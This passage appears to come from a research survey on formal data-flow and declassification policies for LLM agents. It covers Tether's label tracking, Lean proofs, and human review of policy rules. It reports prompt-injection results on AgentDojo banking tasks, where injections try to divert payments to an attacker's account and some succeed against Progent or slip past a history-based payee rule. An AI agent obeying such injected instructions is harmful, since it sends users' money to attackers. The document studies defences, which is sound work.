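Most of these tools examine one request at a time, consisting of a user, an action, a resource and some context. But whether data may flow somewhere can also depend on what happened earlier. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, and runs the same upload command again. The system should allow the first upload and block the second.

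A Cedar policy could use this history if each request included the data's current label. The payment policy might then require a trusted account number, and a verifier could prove that it does. But the format rule has already marked the number as trusted, so the verified policy allows the payment. To catch the fault, a reviewer has to check every rule that changes labels as well as the final permission.

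Tether comes closest to doing this formally. It runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, infers from low-level system activity where data moved, and updates the labels. The changes take effect only if the policy permits them. Sistla and colleagues write the policy in Lean, so they can prove statements about sequences of actions, such as that the agent never accesses the network after reading a sensitive file. On two benchmarks for coding agents, one policy blocked every attack within the system's scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes activity that Tether cannot trace, such as database queries, and attacks that depend only on meaning.

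None of the eleven kinds of action in Tether's model is a declassification. A file's label falls only when a command deletes or replaces its contents. The proofs are therefore good evidence that a solver or proof assistant can check flow rules, but not that it can check exceptions to those rules. The user also has to supply the initial labels, and a proof cannot show that those labels are right.

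Exceptions make it harder to state what a proof should establish. *VERONICA* (2020), which presents a method for proving that concurrent programs keep secrets, discusses a policy that permits the release of a person's birth day or birth month. A simple version checks only that the released value equals one of the two. It would accept a program that releases the day for people born before 2000 and the month for everyone else, which also reveals something about the birth year. The format rule has the same weakness because it checks the value but not who chose it.

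A specification written by a model still needs human review. In *interwhen*, a model turns a written policy into a formal specification, then writes the checking code in Lean with a proof that the code agrees with the specification. Nobody has to inspect the code, but a reviewer has to read the specification and decide whether it expresses what the organisation wants.

Yu and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks show that very simple checks can work well when the requirement behind them is good. The written policy allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. The rules compiled from it refused every payment to the attacker's account in 288 attacked runs. When they ran Progent with the same agent model, 16 attacks succeeded. Twelve of these were on two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the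 account, so a policy derived from the request would have no criterion for the account number.

The written policy itself had limits. In 8 of the 288 runs, an injection diverted a payment to another account already in the history, which the policy permits. The rules also blocked a genuine bill because its account number appeared only in the bill. Proving that the code matched the policy would have uncovered neither problem. A reviewer would have needed to ask whether "appears in the history" was the right test of a payee.

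### Whether people review rules well

No controlled study appears to have tested how well people review declassification rules for agents. The experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan concern approving an agent's actions and setting broad permissions, not finding faults in a written rule.

The most relevant study of rule review is small and predates LLM agents. In *Policy by Example* (2017), eight people each specified five policies by making decisions about example cases. Three months later, they reviewed their decisions by hand in a spreadsheet, then again with software meant to help them find mistakes they had missed. They were correcting their own choices about their own data, whereas an administrator who reviews an endorsement has to judge someone else's rule and imagine what an attacker could do with it.

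*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on generating access policies, calls for testing policy-writing tools with human participants and warns that standard usability questionnaires may be unsuitable. A questionnaire could show that reviewers found the format rule easy to understand, but not whether they noticed that a thief's account number also has a valid format.
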